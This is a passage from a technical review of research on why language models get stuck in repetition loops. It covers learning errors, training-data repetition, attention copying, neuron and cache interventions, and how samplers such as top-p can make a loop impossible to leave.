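Loops can also begin when no step is hard. In a second graph experiment, the training walks followed one of the five paths at random on every visit to the root, and went back to the start after reaching a wrong endpoint. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by only about 0.05, but the errors persisted from one visit to the next. The same path ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept selecting it. The model took its most-visited path almost 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of cases.

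Copying earlier choices from the context cannot explain all of the model's persistence. The second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding never takes that path, so the model had no earlier choice of it to copy.

OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake, repeating this cycle several times. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that in many failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems, the model repeatedly returned to approaches it had already found to be wrong. This happened with both greedy decoding and top-p, and less often in larger models.

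### Why temperature is a stopgap

Looping became rarer in every reasoning model as the temperature rose, and largely disappeared at the highest settings. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap because it doesn't correct the learning errors. They demonstrated this with a version of the hard graph task in which the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At temperature 1, the trained model took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal 72% of the time within a budget that let the perfect learner reach it nearly every time. Randomness helped the model escape loops, but the model still gave the correct turn too little probability.

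When the errors were small, random sampling was enough to overcome them. In the experiment with five equally likely paths, raising the temperature above zero lifted accuracy from 44% to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. The OpenThinker3 models look more like the hard case, since they wrote longer answers than their teacher even at temperatures where they rarely looped. Raising the temperature also doesn't always remove the loops. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), Qwen3-8B looped on 14.5% of the 200 stories it reviewed under greedy decoding, and still looped on 4.5% at temperature 1.

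Changing the training examples worked better on the graphs. When the training walks were slightly more likely to take new paths, the model stopped looping under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might also benefit from examples where a repeated decision leads to a new choice, but they did not test this on real text.

### Does a better model loop less?

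If learning errors cause loops, more capable models should loop less. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern within model families whose members differed in size, amount of training or instruction tuning. The paper describes repetition as a fallback that models use when they are uncertain. More advanced models tended to invent facts instead of repeating themselves. Random sampling reduced repetition but increased the invented facts, which are harder to detect.

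Damaging a model has the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues removed parts of their Llama model to make it more efficient, then trained it further to recover lost performance. Its repetition rate under greedy decoding rose from 26.6% to about 63%, though the extra training may have contributed to the increase.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, and found no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. But their totals combine two kinds of loop, which behave differently:

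| Model | Loops of repeated statements | Loops of repeated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% |

In both families, the larger models had fewer loops of repeated statements. Loops of repeated digits showed no such trend, and in Qwen3 they increased with size. These digit loops came mostly from arithmetic tasks that require long strings of digits, such as square roots, where a correct calculation can contain long runs of zeros. They were also common in models with no training in reasoning. Learning errors on hard steps therefore seem to explain statement loops better than digit loops.

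Duan and colleagues also found that statement loops tend to start when the model reaches an impasse. The model keeps proposing to try again, in sentences that differ in wording but produce similar internal states, and only later begins to repeat itself word for word. A detector that monitored those states caught 64% to 76% of the loops, depending on the model, on average more than 1,300 tokens in advance. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. A test for repeated tokens may therefore detect a loop well after the reasoning has stopped making progress.

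### Repetition in the training data

Another possibility is that models repeat themselves because their training text does. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measured repetition as the share of two-token sequences that duplicate another one in the same text:

$$\text{rep-2} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct pairs}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

They sorted each of five datasets by this measure, divided it into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output under greedy decoding. They also amplified the repetition in their training text by a factor of more than ten.

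The most repetitive texts in a collection probably differ from the others in subject and style too, so the correlation alone does not show that repetition was the cause. Li and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the text the same and changed which earlier tokens the model could use. Whenever a pair of tokens occurred more than once in a training passage, there was a 0.6 probability that they hid all its occurrences from the model's attention, the mechanism through which a transformer uses earlier tokens. The model still had to predict the repeated words, but it often couldn't use their earlier appearances to do so. They call this repetition dropout and apply it only during training. As a control, they trained another model with the same number of tokens hidden at random.

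The results for Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, were as follows:

| Training | rep-2 of output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text | 3.6% | – |

Hiding repeated tokens reduced repetition far more than hiding random ones. The same was true for legal opinions, where rep-2 fell from 51.7% to 10.2%, and for web pages, where it fell from 74.0% to 25.2%. Hiding repeated tokens also made the language model worse, raising its perplexity on Wikitext-103 by 29%.

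Perplexity probably rose because most repetition in human writing is useful. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated pairs and found that about half served a grammatical purpose, a quarter concerned the subject of the text, and a quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, its predictions became noticeably worse only for words tied to the subject. An article about a general will mention the general's name again, so a model that has learned to copy the name will predict the article better. Loops may occur when a model does the same copying where it doesn't belong.

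In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that immediately repeated sentences make up only 0.02% of Wikitext-103. Models trained on it have almost no loops to imitate, so they must be generalizing from ordinary repetition. The effect of the data is therefore less direct than the title *Repetition In Repetition Out* suggests. Repetition dropout also left repetition in the data, but made it harder for the network to learn to copy.

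Li and colleagues argue that other remedies work mainly because they also penalize repeated words. In one test, they used ScaleGrad, a training method that favors words not yet used in the passage. It reduced rep-2 from 47.1% to 12.5% when it treated every earlier word as used, and to 17.5% when it covered only words that actually repeated. Covering the same number of randomly chosen earlier words still reduced rep-2 to 23.0%, about 70% of the full improvement. Repeated words therefore matter more than others, but they do not explain the whole benefit.

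Evidence from larger models supports the same conclusion but is less controlled. In Meta's OPT family, repetition dropped sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and improved little after that. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on instructions and answers with little repetition, which lowered its rep-2 from 47.8% to 15.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on Wikipedia text converted to the same format raised rep-2 to 54.1%. However, the two datasets differ in many ways besides how often they repeat words.

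### Can the same data produce different results?

Data alone cannot explain why OpenThinker3-1.5B loops so much more than the teacher whose text it learned from. But the learning-error explanation also depends on the data, because the training text determines p, the probability of the easy step. If p were 0.05 instead of 0.3 in the earlier example, each of the five hard steps would have a probability of 0.19, and greedy decoding would not choose the easy one. Reasoning text contains a lot of restating and backtracking, which raises p. Pipis and colleagues think this may be why the Qwen and Phi-4 reasoning models loop heavily while related models without reasoning training hardly loop at all.

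Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. The test gives a model two random tokens, takes its most probable next token, and then repeats this with only the latest two tokens as context. It records the share of 96 starting pairs that end with a single token repeating forever. The figure was 43% for Pythia-160M but 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a similar-sized transformer from the same laboratory. Larger models in each family showed the same pattern.

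Most of these models tended toward the same token, the line break, but they differed in whether one line break led to another. The training text may therefore influence which token a model reaches, while something else in the model affects whether it keeps repeating that token. Vera Zúñiga doesn't identify that other factor, and the two families differ in several details of their training. The test is also far from normal use, since real models process more than two tokens and even a nine-token prompt can change the result.

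### Words that lead back to themselves

The third explanation locates the problem in language. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, began with a Markov model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. A matrix B holds its probabilities, with $B_{ij}$ the chance that word j follows word i. The chance of being back at word i after k steps is then the i-th diagonal entry of $B^k$. They defined the average repetition probability as

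$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. The exponent is 2k because a loop of k steps counts as repetition only if it occurs twice. The vocabulary has n words and ζ is the share of nonzero entries in B, so ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Greedy decoding allows only one next word, so ζn is 1. The terms of the sum then need not shrink, and R can become infinite.

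Fu and colleagues derived an upper limit for R from this definition:

$$R \le \frac{\sqrt{r}\left(\sum_{i,j}(B_{ij}-\mu_i)^2 + \sum_i (1-b_i)^2\right)}{\sigma_n(\zeta n I - B^2)}$$

Here r is the rank of $B^2$, $\mu_i$ is the average of row i, $b_i$ is the chance that the text ends after word i, I is the identity matrix and $\sigma_n$ is the smallest singular value. The first sum measures how unevenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. The limit rises as this spread becomes more uneven and falls as the end token becomes more likely.

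Truncation makes the distribution more uneven. For the four-token example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08, the sum of squared differences from the mean is 0.14. Top-p 0.9 raises it to 0.20, and top-p 0.5, which keeps only the most likely token, raises it to 0.75. Fu and colleagues concluded that top-p can make repetition worse if the temperature stays fixed.

Top-p sampling can increase repetition, although a higher limit does not prove that it will. In a Markov model, the probability of going around a loop is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Rescaling under top-p 0.9 can multiply each step's probability by up to 1/0.9, so a five-token loop can become up to 69% more probable if top-p removes none of its steps. Loops that need a removed token become impossible, so the overall effect depends on the model. The Llama results from Dubois and colleagues fit the prediction,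 since variety fell steadily as they lowered top-p.

On this view, top-p helps because it removes the tail of unlikely tokens, which makes a higher temperature safe. Fu and colleagues adjusted each method until its text was about as predictable as human writing. Temperature sampling alone reached that level at a temperature of 0.75, and 21.5% of its word sequences were repeats. With top-p set to 0.9, they could raise the temperature to 0.85, and 19.5% were repeats. The gain was small, and top-p made almost no difference in translation.

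Fu and colleagues also attribute repetition to words with high inflow. A word's inflow is the sum of the probabilities with which all other words lead to it, or the total of its column in B. A high-inflow word is easy to return to from almost any other word. To reduce repetition, they merged common pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary entries, a method they call rebalanced encoding. It lowered the share of repeated sequences to 15.6%, although human raters scored its repetition almost the same as top-p's (3.40 against 3.38 out of 5).

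Later tests cast doubt on the role of inflow. Li and colleagues found that merging high-inflow pairs reduced rep-2 from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that repeated within a passage reduced it almost as much, to 43.6%, and affected about a quarter as many words. When they merged the same number of high-inflow words at random, repetition rose to 52.4%. Vera Zúñiga checked the tokens on which 13 models tended to settle. Twelve of the 13 had very high inflow, as common words nearly always do, but only one had unusually high inflow compared with tokens of similar frequency.

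Xu and colleagues' more basic objection was that real language models use much more context than the previous word. Fu and colleagues had extended their results to such models by assuming that the wider context shifts each probability by a small random amount that averages zero. But repetition shifts probabilities in a consistent direction. A Markov model gives "oranges" the same probability after "I love" whether or not the text already contains "I love oranges", whereas the language model that Xu and colleagues tested usually made the word more likely the second time.

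## Why does each repetition make the next one more likely?

A phrase usually becomes more probable each time it appears in a model's context, which creates a feedback loop. Holtzman and colleagues found this in their 2019 experiments for the vast majority of phrases they tested, regardless of length, even when they sampled the phrases at random instead of taking them from human writing.

### Measuring the rise

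Xu and colleagues measured the effect, which they call self-reinforcement, in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikitext-103. They repeated a sentence 100 times and recorded the probability the model assigned to each token in every copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 made of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Because they supplied the copies themselves, they could test any sentence. A model generating its own text doesn't loop on every prompt, and its loops often contain small variations.

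Let $P_{n,l}$ be the probability of the sentence's l-th token when n complete copies already precede it, and let L be the number of tokens in the sentence. The average token probability is

$$\mathrm{TP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} P_{n,l}$$

The rate of increased probability is the share of tokens that are more probable than they were in the original sentence:

$$\mathrm{IP}_n = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\left(P_{n,l} > P_{0,l}\right)$$

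The winner rate (WR) counts only tokens that have become more probable and are also the model's top choice, the one greedy decoding would pick.

For example, suppose the four tokens of a sentence have probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.60 at first, and 0.30, 0.70, 0.04 and 0.80 when the sentence is repeated. The average token probability (TP) rises from 0.29 to 0.46, and IP is 75% because three of the four tokens became more likely. If some other token is more likely than the one at 0.30, WR is 50%, because only the tokens at 0.70 and 0.80 both rose and are the most likely at their positions.

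After a single copy, IP was above 90% in all three collections. Some of this first increase could come from having more context, since the original sentence had nothing before it. But extra context alone would not make a random string predictable, and the probabilities of the random strings rose too. In one of them, "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine", the probability of "rounds" rose with almost every added copy.

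All three measures kept rising with further copies and then leveled off. The level they reach matters because a loop continues only if the sampler picks every token in the repeated span. Under pure sampling, the chance of completing another copy of a ten-token sentence is about 0.1% if each token has a probability of 0.5, 60% at 0.95, and 90% at 0.99.

The more probable a sentence was at the start, the faster its probability rose with repetition and the higher it reached. Probability rose faster for sentences from Wikipedia and books than for the random strings, and Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by starting probability.

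Each copy could raise the log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, of tokens in likely and unlikely sentences equally and still produce this result. Suppose that three copies raise a token's log-odds by 3, whatever its starting probability. A token that starts at 0.3 would reach 0.90, while one that starts at 0.003 would reach only 0.06.

### Why a small top-p feeds the effect

Greedy decoding and top-p with a small p favor likely text, so they tend to produce the sentences whose probability rises fastest with repetition. A small p also leaves fewer other tokens to sample as the loop's next token becomes more probable. Chen and Wang extended the measurements to eleven newer models and up to 200 repetitions, and found that the probability passed common top-p thresholds within a few copies.

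Xu and colleagues suggest that random sampling breaks loops and also makes them less likely to start, because it produces less probable sentences. A different word early in a repeated sentence can have a large effect, because the words after it no longer follow the same context as in the earlier copies.

These measurements do not show what in the network changes the probabilities. Xu and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of copying the token that followed an earlier match, but they did not establish this. They also used their findings to design DITTO, a training method that teaches a model to make repeated sentences less likely.

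### How attention copies earlier text

A transformer's attention consists of many separate heads, and these can do the copying. A head computes a query vector q for the current position, and a key vector k and a value vector v for each token in the context. The weight on token i is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the vectors. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, so tokens whose keys match the query contribute most.

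Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that use this operation to continue patterns. If the context contains A followed by B, and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This takes two steps in different layers, which *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it. The position of B now also holds the information that A came before.
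2. A head in a later layer, working at the new A, finds a match with that information at the position of B. It attends there and raises the probability of B.

Without the earlier step, nothing at the position of B would connect it to the new A, so a single layer is not enough.

Induction heads can continue sequences that never appeared in the training data, which may be why self-reinforcement also occurs with random tokens. Researchers use random tokens to find these heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) gives a model a random sequence twice and measures how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is averaged over 1,000 sequences.

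Causal evidence also comes from a larger model, Llama-3-8B. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) blocked this attention pattern in 1% of the model's induction heads, which reduced performance on pattern-completion tasks about as much as disabling those heads entirely. The experiment shows that the model uses the heads to continue patterns, though it did not test runaway loops.

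A simplified calculation shows how such copying could produce both the rise and the ceiling. Imagine a ten-token loop after 100 tokens of other text. At each step, one token in every earlier copy is the right one to copy. Give those matching tokens a score of 3 before the exponential, and every other token a score of 0. After n copies, the share of attention on the matching tokens is

$$\frac{n e^3}{n e^3 + 9n + 100}$$

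This is 16% after one copy, 41% after five and 59% after 20. It can never exceed 69%, because each new copy adds one matching token and nine that do not match. A real model has many heads, and their scores can change as the loop grows, so these percentages only illustrate the shape of the curve.

### Loops with different internal causes

Copying from the context may not explain how a loop starts, since at first there is no earlier copy. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, compared two conditions in which Pythia-1.4B produced the same repeated text. In the natural condition, the model continued the first 50 characters of a human sentence. Under greedy decoding, 82% of 16,000 such openings led to repetition. In the prompted condition, the model received two copies of the span it had repeated, with no other text.

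The probability of the repeated tokens rose in both conditions. In natural loops it was already high in the first cycle, while in prompted loops it started much lower and rose sharply once the context contained about two copies. The choice of examples explains part of this difference, because the natural prompts had already led the model into that loop, whereas a single copy of the span had not been selected for doing so.

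The researchers also estimated how much each attention head favored the loop's next token over its strongest rival. Two heads favored it in both natural and prompted loops, but in natural loops their effect peaked only after two cycles, when the context contained enough repetition to copy. A third head was active mainly in natural loops, and a fourth mainly in prompted ones.

In natural loops, many of the remaining heads gave some support to the repetition, and none strongly counteracted it. In prompted loops, most had little effect, while a few increasingly favored a token that would break the pattern. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins with broad support from the context and that copying contributes later. They did not disable any heads to test this, and in the much smaller Pythia-70M the same two heads dominated in both natural and prompted loops.

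Top-p also affected the two kinds of loop differently. With p below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, but the model often repeated something other than the loop it produced under greedy decoding. One natural prompt ended with the title of a Justice League film and the words "720p HD Free Download". Greedy decoding looped on a similar line about *Mortal Kombat*, while top-p 0.2 looped on the Justice League line. At top-p 0.6, the model wrote about a film with a strong female lead instead. When the prompt already contained the *Mortal Kombat* line twice, the model continued that loop at 0.2, at 0.6 and even under pure sampling.

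Top-p was generally less effective when the prompt contained more copies. Prompted loops then stayed close to the greedy output even at high values of p, while the content of natural loops continued to vary. The test counted an output as repetitive after a single repetition, so the results do not show how many outputs would have looped indefinitely.

### Features that increase repetition

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of repetition in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each list as a sum of a few patterns, or features, from a large learned collection. A feature may correspond to something recognizable, such as political campaigns.

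To find the relevant layers, researchers gave models inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and calculated how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". Middle and final layers contributed most. They then strengthened the features in those layers one at a time and scored the resulting text by how much it reused individual words. If the score reached 0.4, they classified the feature as a repetition feature. The features they found with more than one set of questions were related to names, times and mathematics.

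The table gives the scores for questions that ask for lists when all the repetition features in one layer are changed together. The control was to strengthen an equal number of other features.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
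| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The increase results partly from the method, because Yao and colleagues selected these features for raising the same score. The decrease is better evidence, since it shows that the features contribute to repetition even without being strengthened. Turning the features down changed little on ordinary factual questions, where the models repeated themselves less.

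Turning down the repetition features reduced word reuse more than top-p sampling did, but the gain varied by model. On the list questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.28 under greedy decoding, 0.14 with top-p and 0.13 with its repetition features turned down. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.26, 0.19 and 0.13 under the same conditions. These scores measure only reused words, so they can't show whether turning down the features would end an established loop.

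### Can changing a few neurons stop a loop?

If a small, fixed set of components caused loops, permanently changing those components should prevent the loops. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four of Google's Gemma 4 models. The models often looped when asked for long factual lists. When listing the 88 constellations, E2B, the smallest model, was mostly correct up to number 47 and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry.

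The researchers captured an example of a loop and estimated how each neuron affected the probability of its next token, t. They multiplied the neuron's activation a by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the token's log-probability is to that activation:

$$\Delta = -\sum_{\text{positions}} a\,\frac{\partial \log P(t)}{\partial a}$$

A negative score means that removing the neuron should make the loop token less likely. The researchers then edited the highest-ranked candidates and generated complete answers to see which edits worked.

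In E2B, setting the outputs of three such neurons to zero reduced the number of loops in 128 answers from 13 to 4. The other neurons in that layer could apparently sustain the loop without them. Reversing the output of just one neuron, so that it counteracted the loop, eliminated all 13.

That result did not hold up well on new data. The researchers had chosen the neuron using the same prompts and random seeds that produced the result. On 96 new answers, the edit reduced the number that looped only from 6 to 4, which could easily be chance. It fixed five answers but caused loops in three others. The number of answers that ended on their own fell from 90 to 81.

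Larger edits worked better in some models. In the table, the edit to the 26B model disables three experts, subnetworks that the model uses for only some tokens. The fresh answers came from new random seeds, four reworded prompts and two new prompts.

| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 answers used for selection | Loops in 96 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Two neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
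| 26B | Three experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

For comparison, Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits of the same size in each model. The selected edit beat all five in E4B, and in 31B when the model reasoned before answering. In the 26B model, it did no better than the random edits. With or without the edit, loops in the fresh answers occurred only on the reworded prompts, so the test shows little about other kinds of task.

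The neuron rankings also changed from one captured loop to another. In E4B, the correlation between rankings for different loops from the same prompt averaged only 0.056. E4B's three neurons can therefore affect its loops without being the only cause. In E2B, the layers that most affected the next loop token were not the best ones to edit, which suggests that entering a loop and continuing it may depend on different parts of the network.

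Ending a loop did not always produce a good answer. After the two-neuron edit, E2B's answers included 70% of the requested list items, down from 80%. When the researchers allowed 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the larger models often replaced exact loops with endless self-correction. One answer from the 31B model included the words "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly" and kept returning to an episode title that the model could not recall and that changing the neurons could not supply.

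A similar method partly worked in another model family. In Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons reduced the number of repetitive outputs on 400 fresh prompts from 181 to 104. It removed the repetition from 111 outputs but introduced it in 34. Nearly half of the 111 still ran to the token limit.

### Removing the loop from memory

Removing the text being copied is another way to test the copying explanation. During generation, a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some attention heads kept attending to a short, repeated stretch at the end of the context. Each new copy then added nearly identical entries to the cache.

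They explain why this state can be stable. Many models encode positions so that an attention score depends on the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions. If a loop has a period of T tokens, and its queries and keys repeat almost exactly, then

$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-T,\,i-T}$$

where $s_{t,i}$ is the score between the current position t and an earlier position i. The head therefore attends to the same parts of the loop in each cycle, which helps it produce the same output again.

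LoopGuard checks the latest 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a long run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which contain the start of the instructions, a sparse sample of older text, and some recent text outside the loop. The repeated words remain in the output, but the model can no longer attend to the deleted entries.

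LoopGuard was tested on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. On prompts designed to cause loops, 93.5% to 100% of outputs looped with the full cache, compared with 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. Average length fell from about 2,400–2,500 tokens to 1,300–1,500. A common method of saving memory, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, produced loops in at least 99.8% of outputs. This fits the explanation, because a loop draws attention to its own tokens, so this method keeps them in the cache.

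Simply having a shorter memory was not enough. The researchers compared several versions of LoopGuard:

| Version | Outputs that looped | Average number of cache deletions |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 0 |
| Regular deletion without loop detection | 79.8% | 12.5 |
| Detection from confidence alone | 35.4% | 7.6 |
| Full LoopGuard | 1.3% | 4.8 |

The full version still intervened almost five times per output on average, so deleting the repeated entries seems to interrupt the feedback without removing the tendency to start repeating.

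These success rates come from unusually favorable conditions. One set of prompts told the model to draft, correct and expand an interpretation and then repeat the process, so some of the looping simply followed instructions. An output counted as a loop only if it reached 2,480 tokens, and the test used the same thresholds for variety and compressibility as LoopGuard. The test did not measure whether the shorter outputs completed the task correctly. On a separate set of questions that required combining facts from long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 against 50.5 for the full cache, so the deletions did not appear to harm ordinary answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues note that the method can miss text that repeats the same idea in different words.

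## Why can a small top-p make a loop impossible to leave?

When the loop's next token is the most probable one and its probability is at least p, top-p sampling discards every alternative. The sampler must then choose that token, which continues the loop. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They studied how loops end and worked out when each common sampler makes escape impossible.

### How long a loop survives

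While a text stays in a loop, its tokens can come in only one order, so anyone can write out the context at each step in advance. The model gives one fixed set of probabilities for that context, and the sampler has one fixed chance of continuing the loop. Let $s_{n,l}$ be that chance for the l-th token of the repeated unit when n complete copies precede it. To finish another copy, the sampler has to pick all L tokens of the unit in turn, which has the probability

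$$Q_n = \prod_{l=1}^{L} s_{n,l}$$

Starting from k copies, the chance that the loop lasts for at least m more is

$$\prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} Q_j$$

This survival product follows from the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so it holds for every sampler, including those such as Mirostat whose settings change as the text grows. It also makes loops easier to measure, because running the model once over prewritten copies of the loop gives every probability needed. In one check, Chen and Wang calculated a survival probability of 0.786, and repeated sampling gave 0.789.

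Take a ten-token unit with a probability of 0.99 per token, so that Q is about 0.904 under pure sampling. If the probabilities stay the same, the average number of further copies is

$$\frac{Q}{1-Q} = \frac{0.9044}{0.0956} \approx 9.5$$

The loop has less than a 1% chance of lasting another 50 copies.

In practice the probabilities rise with repetition, so the chance of leaving shrinks from one copy to the next. Whether the loop must end then depends on how fast it shrinks. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, use a general rule for any series of chances $p_n$ below 1:

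$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n) = 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} p_n = \infty$$

A model that gives the end token a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t is certain to stop eventually, because these probabilities sum to infinity. If the probability is 1/(eᵗ + 1), the sum is finite, and the model stops with a probability of only about 0.70, even though it could stop at any step. Similarly, if $p_n$ is the chance of leaving a loop during copy n, the model is certain to leave eventually when the sum of $p_n$ over all copies is infinite.

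Du and colleagues also proved that pure sampling from a transformer with a fixed number of layers always stops. The numbers inside such a network, including its logits, stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, so the end token's probability has a floor above zero. Every other token's probability has a floor for the same reason, so pure sampling from a transformer must eventually leave any loop. But the floor may be too low to help. Chen and Wang measured a 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ chance of leaving at one position.

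### When top-p removes the exit

Let q be the continuation probability, the one the model itself gives to the loop's next token. Top-p keeps a token if all strictly more probable tokens add up to less than p. For p above one half, there are two cases:

- **q is at least p.** Every other token has a probability of at most 1 − q, which is less than q. The loop token is more probable than any of them and reaches p by itself, so top-p drops all the others.
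- **q is below p.** If the loop token is the most probable, the runner-up stays, because the only probability above it is q. If some other token is the most probable, that token stays.

Chen and Wang therefore state that, for p above one half, a position locks exactly when the continuation probability reaches p, since a token with that probability must be the most probable one. The same argument covers smaller values of p if the loop token is also required to be the most probable. With p = 0.3, for example, a loop token with probability 0.35 does not lock the position if another token has probability 0.60, because top-p keeps only the other token and the loop breaks immediately.

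At p = 0.3, the model can assign 70% of its probability to other tokens and still be unable to leave the loop, as long as none of them is more probable than the loop token. As p approaches zero, the most probable token always reaches the threshold on its own, and top-p becomes greedy decoding.

In the ten-token example, top-p 0.9 raises each continuation probability from 0.99 to exactly 1. A loop that would have lasted about 95 more tokens under pure sampling now never ends, as long as each continuation probability stays at or above 0.9 before truncation.

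A loop can still end if top-p keeps a second token at even one position. Suppose that nine of the loop's ten tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.85, with a rival at 0.08 and the rest spread thinly. Top-p 0.9 keeps the loop token and the rival at the tenth position, and rescaling raises the loop token to 0.85/0.93, or 0.914. The loop then lasts for 10.6 more copies on average, about three times the 3.5 under pure sampling.

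Lee and colleagues describe this intermediate case with a simple formula. If the kept tokens that continue the loop have a total probability a, and the kept tokens that leave it have a total e, the chance of staying in the loop for one more step is

$$\rho = \frac{a}{a+e}$$

In the example, a is 0.85 and e is 0.08. A lock occurs when e is zero. Tokens outside the kept set do not count toward e, so making the model less certain helps only if an alternative becomes probable enough for top-p to keep it.

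The chance of staying in a loop for 100 steps is ρ^100, so reducing ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts it from 37% to 0.6%. Preventing half of all loops from starting would only halve the number that last that long.

The way top-p is implemented can make a loop easier to lock. The llm-samplers code described earlier drops the token that crosses the threshold. Suppose p = 0.9, the loop token has probability 0.60, and a rival has 0.35. The rival brings the total to 0.95, so the code removes it and leaves only the loop token. The published rule would keep the rival, giving a better than one-in-three chance of escape.

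### Other samplers and the effect of temperature

The conditions for other samplers follow from which tokens they keep:

| Sampler | When the loop token is the only choice |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling | Never |
| Top-k with k of at least 2 | Never |
| Greedy decoding | It is the most probable token |
| Top-p | It is the most probable token and q ≥ p |
| Top-k, then top-p | It is the most probable token and q ≥ p × the total probability of the k tokens |
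| Min-p with setting m | Every rival has a probability below m × q |

For min-p, the probability of the largest rival matters more than the total probability of all rivals. If the loop token has probability 0.80 and ten rivals have 0.02 each, min-p 0.1 sets its threshold at 0.08 and removes all ten, so the loop can't end. Top-p 0.9 would keep some of them. When the loop token's probability is above about 0.91, min-p 0.1 removes every rival however the remaining probability is divided, because no rival can reach a tenth of the loop token's probability.

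Applying top-k before top-p also makes a lock easier to reach. If the 20 most probable tokens hold 0.94 of the probability and the loop token has 0.85, top-k with k = 20 rescales the loop token to 0.904, and top-p 0.9 then keeps only that token.

Temperature can change whether the model is able to leave a loop only if it is applied before truncation. If the program truncates first, as llama.cpp does by default, temperature only redistributes probability among the remaining tokens. If only one token remains, it has probability 1 at any temperature.

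If the program applies temperature first, a low temperature makes locks more likely. At temperature t, the loop token's probability becomes

$$q_t = \frac{q^{1/t}}{q^{1/t} + \sum_{v} P(v)^{1/t}}$$

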